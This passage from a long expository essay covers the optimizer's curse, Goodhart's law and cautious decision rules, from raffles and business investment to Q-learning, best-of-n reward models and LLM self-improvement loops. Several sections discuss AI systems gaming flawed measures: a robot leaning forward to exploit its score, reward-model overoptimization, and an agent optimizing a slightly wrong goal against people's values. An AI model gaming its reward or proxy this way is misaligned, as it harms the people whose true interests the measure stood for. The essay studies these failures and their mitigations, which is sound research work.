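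This is fairly good evidence that matching helps, and the original figures don't appear to be inflated. But the intervals are wide, and many are also consistent with a gain half as large as the model predicted. Bastani and colleagues consider this middling amount of data the most dangerous. About 30,000 past cases are enough to train a convincing model, but too few to check it precisely when they are spread over 43 locations.

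Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization may have protected them by making their models understate the differences between locations. In the two-city example, however, regularization created a false gain. Regularization can bias a forecast in either direction, and only the actual outcomes can show which.

### When the measure itself is wrong

The refugee algorithm is designed to get people into work within about three months, because agencies can easily track that. A job is only part of what makes a refugee's new life go well, so even a perfect forecast of employment could lead to a bad assignment. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. All four could affect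 the daughter who chose a restaurant by its score.

- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for whatever separates the score from the true value. This is the optimizer's curse, except that the gap needn't come from a small sample. Even ten thousand reviews show what diners in general like, which may not be quite what her parents like. Shrinkage can correct for this if she knows how closely their tastes match.
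- **Extremal.** The relationship between score and value may be different at the top. Her parents may agree with the reviewers about ordinary restaurants but hate the twenty-course tasting menus that get the highest scores. Here the errors can average zero across the whole town and still be large and positive among the restaurants she is likely to pick, so a correction based on ordinary restaurants will fail. The drug dose was an example of this.
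- **Causal.** Acting on the measure can break its link with the goal. Suppose an owner wants to improve his restaurant and tracks his progress by its score. If he gives a free dessert to everyone who leaves a review, the score rises but the food stays the same. This can happen with a single restaurant, so it doesn't require any selection.
- **Adversarial.** Other people may exploit the measure. Once owners know that diners choose by score, those with the worst food have the most to gain from fake reviews. The errors are then no longer accidental, and they grow as more people rely on the scores. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them.

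Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, coined the name *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. Suppose people give a powerful agent a formal goal that differs only slightly from what they value for almost all outcomes. If the agent searches a huge number of outcomes for the one that scores highest on this goal, it will tend to find one whose score greatly exceeds its true value, even if the agent has no ill will. A more capable agent searches more widely, so it is more likely to find one of these rare errors.

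The optimizer's curse comes from errors in an agent's estimates of how well each option serves its goal, and better evidence reduces those errors. Goodhart's curse also includes errors in the goal itself, which the same evidence may not correct. If the executive's company values projects by profit alone, and the most profitable one would poison a river, better forecasts will only make her more confident in that project. Once it is built, she won't be disappointed, because the profit will match her forecast, and the people who live downstream will discover the mistake instead.

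Yudkowsky worries that an agent designed to be uncertain about its goal, so that it listens when people object, could still settle on the wrong goal. The agent also needs a rule for learning what people value. If that rule is flawed, the agent will become more confident in the wrong goal as it learns, and will stop treating objections as evidence.

Optimizing an imperfect measure doesn't always end badly. If the measure and the true value follow bell curves and are positively correlated, the option with the highest measure still has the highest expected true value, as with the executive's top project. Yudkowsky's account leaves open exactly when the curse applies, but much depends on how common extreme errors are.

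### Heavy-tailed errors

The luck in the simulation of firms was *heavy-tailed*, with extreme values much more common than in a bell curve. Errors in estimates can be heavy-tailed too. Suppose that charities' true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives and that 99% of the estimates have noise of 50. The other 1% contain a blunder, such as a false assumption, that raises the noise to 1,000. The agent can't tell which estimates contain blunders.

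Across all the estimates, the noise has a standard deviation of about 112. An agent that knows this figure but assumes the noise follows a bell curve will use an α of 0.44 for every charity. The table compares the agent's corrected values with the right ones, which come from applying Bayes' rule to the true mixture of ordinary errors and blunders.

| Estimate (lives) | Corrected value, assuming a bell curve | Right corrected value |
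|---|---|---|
| 200 | 89 | 159 |
| 300 | 133 | 231 |
| 400 | 178 | 198 |
| 500 | 222 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 445 | 10 |

The agent knows the spread of the true effects and the size of the noise, but it still gets every row wrong. It is too skeptical of ordinary estimates and far too trusting of extremely high ones. As with the lucky firms, a charity with an estimate of 300 is a much better choice than one with an estimate of 1,000, a reversal that no fixed α can produce.

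Searching more widely then does harm. If all the estimates had noise of 50, an agent that picked the highest would save about 183 lives with thirty charities to choose from and about 290 with a thousand. With the blunders included, it would save about 160 with thirty charities and about 20 with a thousand, because the highest estimate in a list that long is nearly always a blunder. An agent that corrected the estimates properly would still benefit from the longer list.

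But the agent may have no way to discover the blunders. If it carefully checked thirty past estimates, there would be a 74% chance of finding no blunders. In that case, it would conclude that its noise was 50, use an α of 0.8, and value the charity with an estimate of 1,000 at 800 lives. Rare, enormous true effects, like that of the $5 million project, are just as hard to detect in a small sample.

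### Whether a Bayesian agent has already solved this

If a Bayesian agent's prior, its model of the errors and its measure of value are all correct, it already distrusts high estimates, distrusts noisy ones more, and investigates before it acts on a surprising one. This holds for heavy tails too, since the last column of the table was calculated with Bayes' rule. For this reason, some people in these debates say that statisticians solved the whole problem decades ago.

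Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise its beliefs, but not what to believe at first. The proof that shrinkage removes the overrating averages over the agent's own prior. An agent that mistakes noise of 200 for noise of 50 can follow the rule perfectly and still overrate its options, even though by its own calculations there is no overrating left to correct. Bansak and colleagues have the same reservation about their own Bayesian models, whose protection depends on a reasonable prior.

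The agent could also treat its inputs as uncertain. If it knew that the true effects had a standard deviation of 100 but was unsure about the noise, it could infer from the wide scatter of the fifteen estimates that the noise was closer to 200 than to 50. This is an improvement, and a good reason for an agent to doubt its own accuracy. But it works only because the agent is right about the spread of the true effects, and it can't reveal a harm that the agent never counted, like the poisoned river.

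Measured outcomes are a better test. The agent with the fifteen charities expects to save 311 lives and believes the standard deviation of its remaining error is about 45. On average, the charity it chooses saves 78, about five standard deviations fewer, so a single accurate measurement would usually show that something was badly wrong. Meta can get such a measurement by repeating an experiment, while GiveWell may never get one for deworming. Christian Smith recommends funding some programs whose results donors can measure soon, partly to learn how far they can trust their models.

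## Cautious rules for choosing

An agent without a prior it trusts can't work out how far to shrink its estimates. But it may know roughly how noisy they are, have a way to make new ones, or have a record of what sensible people chose in its position. Each of these can support a conservative rule, under which an option needs more than the highest estimate to be chosen.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, describes a raffle that makes a good test for such rules. The winner can choose any one prize. One is a book worth 10, whose value she estimates with noise of 1. The others are widgets worth 1 each, whose values she estimates with noise of 4. With one widget, she nearly always picks the book. With 99 widgets, she picks it only 32% of the time. With 999, she picks it less than 1% of the time, because some widget almost always looks better. Turner argues that by considering so many options,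 the winner selects against her own ability to judge them.

Suppose Turner's version has 99 widgets and a default option of taking 5 in cash instead of a prize. If she goes by the highest estimate, on average her choice will look worth 11.4 but actually be worth 3.9, so she would do better to take the cash.

### Ranking by a lower bound

The winner could subtract twice the noise from each estimate and pick the prize with the highest result. The book then scores about 8, while the best-looking widget, with an estimate of about 11, scores about 3. She gets the book 99% of the time, and her prize is worth 9.9 on average.

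She doesn't need to know what raffle prizes are usually worth, but she does need to know how noisy her estimates are. If she wrongly thinks the noise is 1 for the widgets too, she subtracts 2 from everything and is back to 3.9. For the same reason, the rule can't help her choose among prizes whose estimates really are equally noisy.

Lower bounds are common in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed record of past actions and their results. An action that appears only a few times in the record may look excellent by luck, and the program can't try it to find out. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, called pessimism, which subtracts from each action's estimated value a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about that action. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes two practical versions. One trains two estimators and uses the lower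 of their estimates, and the other lowers the estimates during training.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a short proof of a limit on how much an agent can lose this way, provided that every option's lower bound is below its true value.

1. The chosen option is worth at least its own lower bound.
2. Its lower bound is at least as high as the best option's, because the agent picked the highest.
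3. So the agent loses at most the gap between the best option's true value and that option's lower bound.

The loss depends only on how well the agent can measure the best option. The same argument works for any other option, so the agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best option it has good data on. But the condition gets harder to meet as the list grows. With bounds of two noises, about two of the hundred prizes will have a lower bound above their true value. This does little harm in the raffle because the book is so far ahead, but in general a longer list needs wider bounds.

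Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show how pessimism can reduce returns, using an example equivalent to two slot machines. A program has data only on the first machine, which pays out half the time. Its uncertainty about the second is about ten times as large, so if it penalizes uncertainty heavily enough, it plays the first machine forever. If the second pays out 90% of the time, the program misses about 40 wins in every 100 rounds. A program that instead maximizes its average return over all the possibilities consistent with the data will briefly try the second machine and then settle on the better one. It earns slightly less than the pessimistic program if the second machine is worse, and far more if it is better.

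Ni and colleagues built a system on this principle, with no penalty for uncertainty, and tested it on 33 standard datasets, mostly of simulated robots. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behavior and 5 of the 7 with mediocre but reasonably varied behavior, but on only 3 of the 15 with mediocre behavior and little variety. This makes sense, because staying close to the record lowers performance only a little when the recorded behavior is fairly competent, and a lot when it isn't. Adding back a small penalty made little difference to the average score on the main group of tasks, but the largest penalty cut it from 80 to 57. On one task, however, a penalty nearly doubled the score. The system also retains some caution, because it cuts off its simulated plans where its world models' predictions differ too much.

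How evenly a program applies its pessimism may matter more than how pessimistic it is. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, trained networks to control a simulated arm in four positions around a circle and tested them in the positions between. When the pessimism was applied equally to the four positions, the arm did nearly as well as possible in new positions, even when the pessimism was ten times larger than the highest achievable return. When it was applied unequally, the arm never did better than this, and it got worse as the pessimism increased. In the raffle, subtracting 100 from every prize wouldn't change the winner's ranking, but subtracting 5 from the book alone would.

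### Estimating the winner again

The winner could also make a second, independent estimate of the prize she ranked highest. The error in that estimate had no effect on her choice, so the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose she keeps the prize if the new estimate is above 5, and otherwise takes the cash. The book almost always passes this test, and a widget passes 16% of the time. Her average rises from 3.9 to 6.2. She is no more likely to find the book than before, but she avoids most of the widgets. If she can value the ten best-looking prizes again and take the one with the highest new estimate, she gets the book 88% of the time, for an average of 8.9. The highest new estimate will again tend to be too high, but it is the highest of ten instead of 100.

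The second estimate must be able to reveal the mistake. If she overrated a widget because she mistook brass for gold, looking again in the same light won't help, just as a second sample didn't help the analyst who fitted a straight line to the drug doses.

New evidence also takes time and money to gather, and an agent with a fixed set of data has to hold some of it back to evaluate its choice. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, compare ways of doing this. A single split leaves less data for choosing. Cross-validation rotates the part held back so that all the data gets used, but it is too pessimistic because it evaluates decisions based on less data than the final one. Holding back one observation at a time largely avoids this pessimism, but it requires solving the whole problem again for every observation.

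Iyengar and colleagues instead derive a formula that approximates the selection error, then subtract it from the estimate. They tested it by choosing how cautious to make a portfolio of 40 assets, using 100 observations. The raw estimates made every version look too good, and five-fold cross-validation made them look too bad. The corrected estimates were accurate enough to identify the best level of caution.

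### A margin over the default

A simpler rule is to keep the default unless something looks better by a fixed margin. This doesn't work in the raffle. With a margin of 5, a prize has to look worth more than 10. The book looks that good half the time, but at least one widget does 70% of the time, and her average is 3.8, slightly worse than with no margin. With a margin of 10, she takes the cash nearly every time.

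The margin has to depend on the noise. If she requires a margin of twice each prize's noise, the book has to look worth more than 7 and a widget more than 13. If she then picks the prize with the highest estimate among those that pass, she gets the book 87% of the time and averages 8.9.

A manager who has a prior can use Bayes' rule to calculate the margin. Rasmusen suggests that managers can also find it by trial and error, raising their threshold until they adopt only projects that turn out better than what they replaced. They don't need to understand why this works, and may think they are correcting for staff who get attached to their own projects. But a manager who follows this recipe literally will end up too cautious. At the best threshold, a project that only just passes is worth the same as the default on average, so some of the projects she adopts should turn out worse than the default.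 She also can't tell that her threshold is too high, because she never learns what the rejected projects were worth.

Companies do use large margins. Rasmusen cites a complaint in the *Harvard Business Review* that some firms demanded returns of 30% or more from new investments while earning less than 20% on their existing ones. The critics thought this was timid, but the margin could be about right if projects expected to return 30% typically return 20%.

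### Satisficing

An agent that satisfices sets a threshold and takes an option that meets it, rather than looking for the best one. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) shows that such an agent is still subject to the curse. Whenever it accepts an uncertain option because the estimate exceeds a positive threshold, it will tend to overrate that option, even if there was only one to consider. This happens because an option is more likely to pass the threshold when the error in its estimate is favorable.

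World Bank figures that Rasmusen cites fit this pattern. The bank forecast an average return of 17% on new projects in 1968 and 29% in 1980. Later estimates of the actual returns averaged 16% and showed no upward trend. Selection probably explains only part of the gap, because the bank's leadership also wanted to lend more at the time. The projects were still worthwhile, because their returns were well above the cost of capital.

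Suppose the raffle winner looks at the prizes in random order and takes the first that seems worth more than 8. She examines only about 20 of them, but she gets the book just 24% of the time, because about four widgets also seem worth more than 8 and she usually reaches one of those first. Her prize is worth 3.2 on average, less than if she had taken the one with the highest estimate.

Satisficing does much better when a few errors are enormous. In the earlier charity example, where 1% of the estimates contained a blunder, a donor who took the highest of a thousand estimates saved about 20 lives. A donor who takes the first charity with an estimate above 200 saves about 176, because only one in ten of the estimates that pass contains a blunder. She still overrates her choice by about 140 lives on average.

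### Quantilizers

A satisficer can meet its threshold by extreme means. An AI system told to earn at least a certain amount might do so by building another system that earns as much as possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, describes an alternative from Jessica Taylor, then one of its researchers, in *New paper* (2015). Her "quantilizer" starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

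Suppose that half of all past raffle winners took the book and the rest took one of the other prizes at random. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the top tenth of these choices. Few past winners took a widget that looks better than the book, so the book fills most of that tenth. The quantilizer picks the book 93% of the time and averages 9.3, compared with 5.5 for past winners. If past winners had chosen at random from all the prizes, it would pick the book only 10% of the time and average 1.9.

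The rule is mainly meant to limit harms that the estimates miss. A quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/*q* times as often as the trusted distribution does, so its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times as large. Suppose one widget has a faulty battery that will do 100 worth of damage. Past winners took it about 0.5% of the time, so the average damage was 0.5. The quantilizer takes it at most 5% of the time, so the average damage is at most 5. If the fault also made this widget look the best, a maximizer would take it every time. Taylor proved that no other rule achieves a higher estimated value under the same limit on expected harm.

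The limit is useful only to the extent that the trusted distribution is safe. It weakens as *q* shrinks, since picking from the top 1% allows up to a hundred times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. It also weakens with repeated choices. Ten separate choices at *q* = 0.1 can make a sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution, which matters if the harm comes from the combination.

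Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when whatever the estimates leave out could be terrible but can't be wonderful. If it could be wonderful but only moderately bad, either pure imitation or pure optimization gives a better guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with a flawed score. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and a program that maximized the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games. Against a program that imitated the human players, they clearly won only in the hopping game, using the top 1% of examples. They did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. So there is decent evidence that quantilizing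 is better than maximizing a flawed score, but little that it is better than imitation. According to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A rough substitute is to draw, say, ten actions from the trusted distribution and take the one that looks best.

### Whether a caring agent would search less

Turner used the raffle in an argument against a strong reading of Yudkowsky's Goodhart's curse. On that reading, an agent with a slightly wrong idea of what someone values will do something that person hates if it searches hard enough. Turner wants a brother to have a good life by the brother's own standards, but surely has an imperfect idea of what those are. The curse seems to imply that if Turner became far more intelligent, the brother would bitterly regret Turner's help. Turner finds this plainly false.

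The proposed explanation is that a caring agent wouldn't choose in a way that triggers the curse. Turner agrees that rating a huge number of plans and carrying out the top-rated one would go badly, perhaps worse than doing nothing. But someone who knows this, and who cares about the brother rather than the rating, has a good reason not to search that way. A raffle winner who wants a good prize, not just a high estimate, can likewise consider only the book and a handful of widgets. With nine widgets, she gets the book 88% of the time.

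Some critics doubted that Turner could know this by introspection. We may be able to predict that we would change course if we noticed we were hurting someone, but a mistaken idea of what the person wants may also keep us from noticing. Another critic argued that human care works as well as it does because the people being cared for have always been able to object, and that many sincere people in history would have made their loved ones miserable if given unlimited power. Turner's imagined Yudkowsky replies that people don't search hard enough to run into the worst cases.

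Turner later called the presentation somewhat confused, but I think the central point still holds in a limited form. An agent chooses how widely to search, and if it understands its own errors, it can take them into account in that choice. This doesn't help an agent that doesn't know where its errors are. The raffle winner has to know that widgets are harder to value than books, and she needs the same knowledge for a lower bound.

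### Correcting a belief and avoiding a risk

A cautious choice can come from a corrected belief or from a dislike of risk. Suppose someone can have 5 for certain, or toss a fair coin for 12 or nothing. She knows the odds exactly, so she has no estimate to correct, and the toss is worth 6 on average. If she still takes the 5, she does so because she dislikes risk. Economists often model this as diminishing marginal utility, in which each extra unit matters less than the one before. If her utility is the square root of what she gets, the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24, while the toss has an expected utility of only 1.73.

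Risk aversion doesn't cure the optimizer's curse. A raffle winner who takes her estimates at face value sees no risk in a widget that looks worth 12, so she will choose it however much she dislikes risk. The discussion on Forethought's newsletter points out that diminishing marginal utility, unlike quantilizing, is compatible with maximizing expected utility. An agent with diminishing marginal utility still picks the option with the highest estimated utility and still tends to overrate it.

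Rasmusen asks whether regression to the mean or risk aversion better explains a manager who turns down a project that looks worth 110 to keep a current method worth 100. Regression to the mean explains the refusal if the average new project is worth 90 and the noise and the spread of true values are both 15. If the average new project is instead as good as the current method, risk aversion can explain the refusal only if the manager dislikes risk about four times as much as stock market returns imply that investors do. The two explanations also predict opposite responses when the true values of new projects vary more. A manager who corrects for regression to the mean becomes bolder, because a high estimate is more likely to be real, while a risk-averse manager becomes more timid.

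Ranking options by a lower bound combines correcting beliefs with risk aversion. It works as a rough correction where high, noisy estimates are usually mistakes, but it also rejects gambles that are good on average. This matters for a well-meaning agent because correct beliefs help it do more good on average for the people it serves, while risk aversion gives up some of that benefit for security. Those people might want to decide on that trade themselves, or might not want it at all.

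### What caution costs

Caution has worked well in the raffle so far because the prizes that are hard to value are also the bad ones. We now add a painting worth 20, which the winner can value only with noise of 8.

| Rule | Average value, original raffle | Average value, with the painting |
|---|---|---|
| Take the cash | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Highest estimate | 3.9 | 17.7 |
| Highest lower bound (two noises) | 9.9 | 13.0 |
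| Estimate the winner again, or take the cash | 6.2 | 17.6 |
| Margin of 5 over the cash | 3.8 | 17.6 |
| Margin of twice the noise over the cash | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| First estimate above 8 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Quantilizer (*q* = 0.1) | 9.3 | 9.8 |

Taking the highest estimate, one of the worst rules in the original raffle, is now the best. The lower bound picks the painting only 31% of the time, and the quantilizer less than 5% of the time, because past winners seldom chose it. No rule here is best in both raffles, and to tell which raffle it was in, an agent would need much of the prior it lacks. A second estimate comes closest to a safe choice, since it helps a good deal in the first raffle and does almost no harm in the second, apart from the resources needed to make it.

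People rarely notice the good options they reject out of caution unless someone else tries them. Rasmusen observes that if we judge managers by their number of successful new projects, the one who naively takes estimates at face value will look best, because we overlook the bad projects that a careful manager turned down.

Caution can also be right for each firm and still slow down an industry. In Rasmusen's model, the leading firm has more to lose from a change, so it demands a larger margin and does less research. The lagging firm is therefore more likely to improve on the industry's best practice. But a cautious firm can still innovate a great deal if it investigates enough ideas. Rasmusen imagines one that investigates 200, expecting ten to look better than what it has and only three to clear its threshold.

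Caution does more damage when people apply it at several stages. Suppose a project looks 80 better than average, and the right correction is to halve that, to 40. If the analyst, her manager and the executive each halve it without telling the others, the estimate falls to 10, and they choose a default that is 20 better than average instead. Rasmusen suggests that the staff report what they measured and the boss make the adjustment, because she has seen more projects and has a better idea of what they are usually worth.

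If an agent can easily try actions and undo them, it should favor uncertain options instead of avoiding them. A program that learns by acting, rather than from a fixed record, usually adds a bonus for uncertainty, whereas a pessimistic program subtracts a penalty. If an action is worse than the program estimated, the program learns this by trying it and then stops choosing it. Rasmusen likewise notes that a firm able to reverse its decisions quickly may be right to favor new methods, and in the extreme case could try each one briefly before settling on the best.

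Suppose the raffle winner can take a prize home, learn its true value and exchange it for another. She should start with the prize that has the highest upper bound, its estimate plus twice the noise. That is almost always the painting, and once she knows it is worth 20, she will usually have no reason to try anything else. Without the painting, she would try about 23 widgets before she got to the book. This is fine if exchanges are free. If each one costs 0.1, she will have spent about 2.3 by then and will end up with 7.7 even if she stops there. Choosing by lower bound would have given her 9.9 at once. She also may not be able to exchange a widget if it has the faulty battery.

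## Selection error in AI training and search

AI systems often act on the highest of many noisy estimates, both during training and when they choose an answer. Researchers can rerun these systems and check what each option was worth, including the ones the system rejected, so they can measure selection error more directly than a company that never finds out what its rejected projects would have earned.

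### Learning the value of actions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Q-learning, which dates from 1989, is one of the most popular methods. For each action *a* in each situation, or state, *s*, the program keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow. After acting, it sees an immediate reward *r* and the next state *s′*, and moves its estimate toward

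*r* + γ × (the highest estimate in state *s′*)

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Every update therefore contains a maximum over noisy estimates. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the resulting overestimate. If the *n* actions in the next state are equally good, and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the highest estimate is on average too high by ε × (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1). With five actions, that is two thirds of ε.

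The excess then passes back from each state to the one before it. Suppose every state has five equally good actions, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. Each update keeps 95% of the excess from the next state and adds about 0.063 of its own. After ten such steps the estimates are about 0.51 too high, and on a very long path the excess approaches 1.27. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the program will value distant states at more than 1.

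Overestimating every value by the same amount would not change the program's choices. But to find the goal, the program needs estimates that rise as it gets closer, and far from the goal the true values differ very little from one step to the next. A small overestimate in the wrong place can therefore reverse the order of the estimates. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that for a path of 60 steps with five actions, ε must be below 0.0094 in an unfavorable case, which is less than 1% of the goal's reward. In their simulation of a robot with five possible movements, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98. One version of the program often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

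*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested Q-learning on roulette, where walking away is worth exactly $0 and nearly all of the 170 possible one-dollar bets lose about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, the program valued every bet at more than $22. A different learning rate lowered this to about $9.60, but a program acting on either estimate would never stop betting. After each bet the player is back at the same table, so the value of every bet includes the highest estimate for the next one. With a discount factor of 0.95, an excess of $1 per round builds up to $20.

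Q-learning's overvaluation differs from the uncertainty bonus that helps a program explore. That bonus shrinks as the program gathers data, but Q-learning still overvalued bets it had tried 100,000 times.

Van Hasselt's remedy uses one estimator to choose and another to evaluate.

1. The program keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and uses each new experience to update one of them, picked at random.
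2. To update A, it finds the action in the next state that A rates highest.
3. It then uses B's estimate of that action instead of A's. When it updates B, the roles are reversed.

Like the raffle winner's second estimate, B's estimate of the chosen action isn't inflated by the choice. But A sometimes picks an action that isn't the best, so B's estimate tends to be slightly below the best action's value.

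An agent can make better choices even when its forecasts remain inaccurate. In a small maze with very noisy rewards, Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, although its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly closer to the truth after 10,000 steps.

It was still unclear whether overrating harmed larger systems. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, studied DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games from the screen. The games were deterministic, so the errors came from learning, not from chance in the games. They proved that errors from any source inflate the highest estimate. If *m* actions are equally good and their errors cancel out but have a mean square of *C*, the highest estimate is at least √(*C* / (*m* − 1)) too high. With two actions, one estimate is as much too high as the other is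 too low, and the program uses the higher one.

DQN greatly overestimated its future rewards in some games, and its scores dropped when the overestimation began. DQN already kept an older copy of its network for other reasons, so van Hasselt and colleagues used the current network to choose each action and the older copy to evaluate it. The estimates became much more accurate, learning became more stable, and scores rose on several games. Since they changed almost nothing else, this is good evidence that overestimation had led DQN to choose worse actions.

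The double estimator has since become a default in this kind of learning, according to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021). *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) describes a more cautious alternative, TD3, which uses the lower of two estimates. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) still calls the 2015 method a partial fix. The older copy comes from the same network, so it shares some of the errors it is meant to catch.

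### Choosing the best of many answers

In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model generates *n* answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers, so the score estimates how much people would like an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method is simple and works with almost any language model, but that a larger *n* makes it easier to find answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.

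*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes an influential 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human judgment and trained other models to imitate it. As they optimized harder against an imitation, the true score, given by the fixed model, rose at first, then stalled or fell. In another 2023 study, cited in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), a quarter of the training labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which human raters disagree, and best-of-*n* got worse once *n* passed 16.

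Ordinary random error doesn't explain such a fall. If the errors follow the same bell curve for every answer, a longer list still yields a better answer on average. The top answer is worse than its score suggests, as with the executive's thirty projects, and Arbuzov calls this the regressional part of the problem.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied other kinds of error, assuming that quality has an upper limit and that the errors don't depend on quality. If the errors follow a bell curve, the quality of the chosen answer approaches that limit as *n* grows. If large errors become rarer at only a constant exponential rate, quality rises and then levels off. If they become rarer more slowly than that, quality eventually falls back to that of an answer picked at random, as it did for the donor whose list contained blunders.

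A reward model's errors can also be systematic, varying with the kind of answer. Suppose half of the answers to a question are right, and scores for both right and wrong answers follow bell curves. Right answers score around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones score around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, because the reward model scores them less consistently. With four answers, the top score is typically about 2, and an answer with that score has a 67% chance of being right. With sixty answers, the top score is typically about 4, and the chance falls to 14%. A long search therefore mostly selects wrong answers, even though right answers score higher on average.

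*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also finds that best-of-*n* can fail in this way when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely. The usual tests of reward models can miss the problem because they measure accuracy over all answers, whereas about half of the answers chosen when *n* is 64 come from the top 1% of scores. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, best-of-*n* failed even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

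Gui and colleagues found that performance in best-of-*n* rarely rises and then falls as *n* grows, at least up to 32 answers, although *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this as a common trend. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with answers that a computer could check. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two answers and was about 6 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, picking the top-scoring answer of 32 was 8 to 17 points less accurate than picking one at random.

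Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to choose a limit on *n* and the other half to test it. In the six problem cases, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with always using 32 answers. This method requires answers whose quality someone can check. A test with 32 answers also can't show what would happen with a thousand. Combining several reward models is another option, but this doesn't remove the errors they share.

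More training data reduces errors that come from limited information. Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard, trained much smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and used them to choose from up to 8,192 answers. The largest gain, as scored by the large model, grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. The pattern held even when noise reversed a third of the comparisons. But because the large model defined what counted as good, the experiment does not measure any difference between what that model scores highly and what is good for people.

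A judge can also seem accurate but be of little use for choosing among answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language model as a judge on 5,000 questions with four answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but picking its favorite achieved only 21% of the gain of perfect selection over a random pick. Much of the correlation came from differences between questions, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same question. Within a question, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs of answers. In a separate test with two answers per question, having the judge compare them directly raised its share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%.

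### Systems that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems now try to improve themselves by changing their own instructions, tools or code and keeping the changes that score better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied a simple version, in which a language model rewrites the instruction it follows.

1. The model sees its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction.
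2. It attempts a fixed set of test items with each version.
3. If the version with the highest score beats the current instruction, that version replaces it, and the loop starts again with the same test items.

The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, and solving grade-school math problems. Hu and Tang used small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and measured true accuracy on 600 items that were not used in the selection. For their main study, they wrote down the hypotheses in advance and ran each version of the loop eight times.

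With 16 test items, the final instruction's test score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the task and model. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The loops still often improved the instructions. On question sorting, the smaller model's held-out accuracy rose by 13.7 points with 16 items and by 24.2 with 256, so the noise in the 16-item test had also led the loop to choose worse instructions. On math, no version gained more than about 3 points. On bank messages, the smaller model's test score rose by 12.5 points with 16 items, while its held-out accuracy hardly changed.

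In earlier runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on held-out items. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was a single sentence such as "Classify the question." Of the later rewrites, only 4% to 39% were improvements, and the average one lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. This resembles the case of the agent with ten plans, where most departures from the default are bad. With 16 test items, the highest-scoring rewrite's true lead over its group's average was only 1% to 51% of its measured lead.

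A standard model of selection with bell-curve noise predicted the average overrating well in the first round. With 16 items, the estimated gains from replacements adopted in that round were 9.1 points too high on average, and the model predicted 9.0. The model was less reliable for individual settings. In one, it predicted 7.0 points when the true figure was 12.9.

In later rounds, the estimated gains from replacements were too high by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the model predicted. A likely reason is that the current instruction had won partly by luck on the same items, so a new version had to beat an inflated score. This has the same effect as requiring a new version to beat the default by a margin, though Hu and Tang did not establish that this explains the smaller error.

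### Stricter rules for accepting a change

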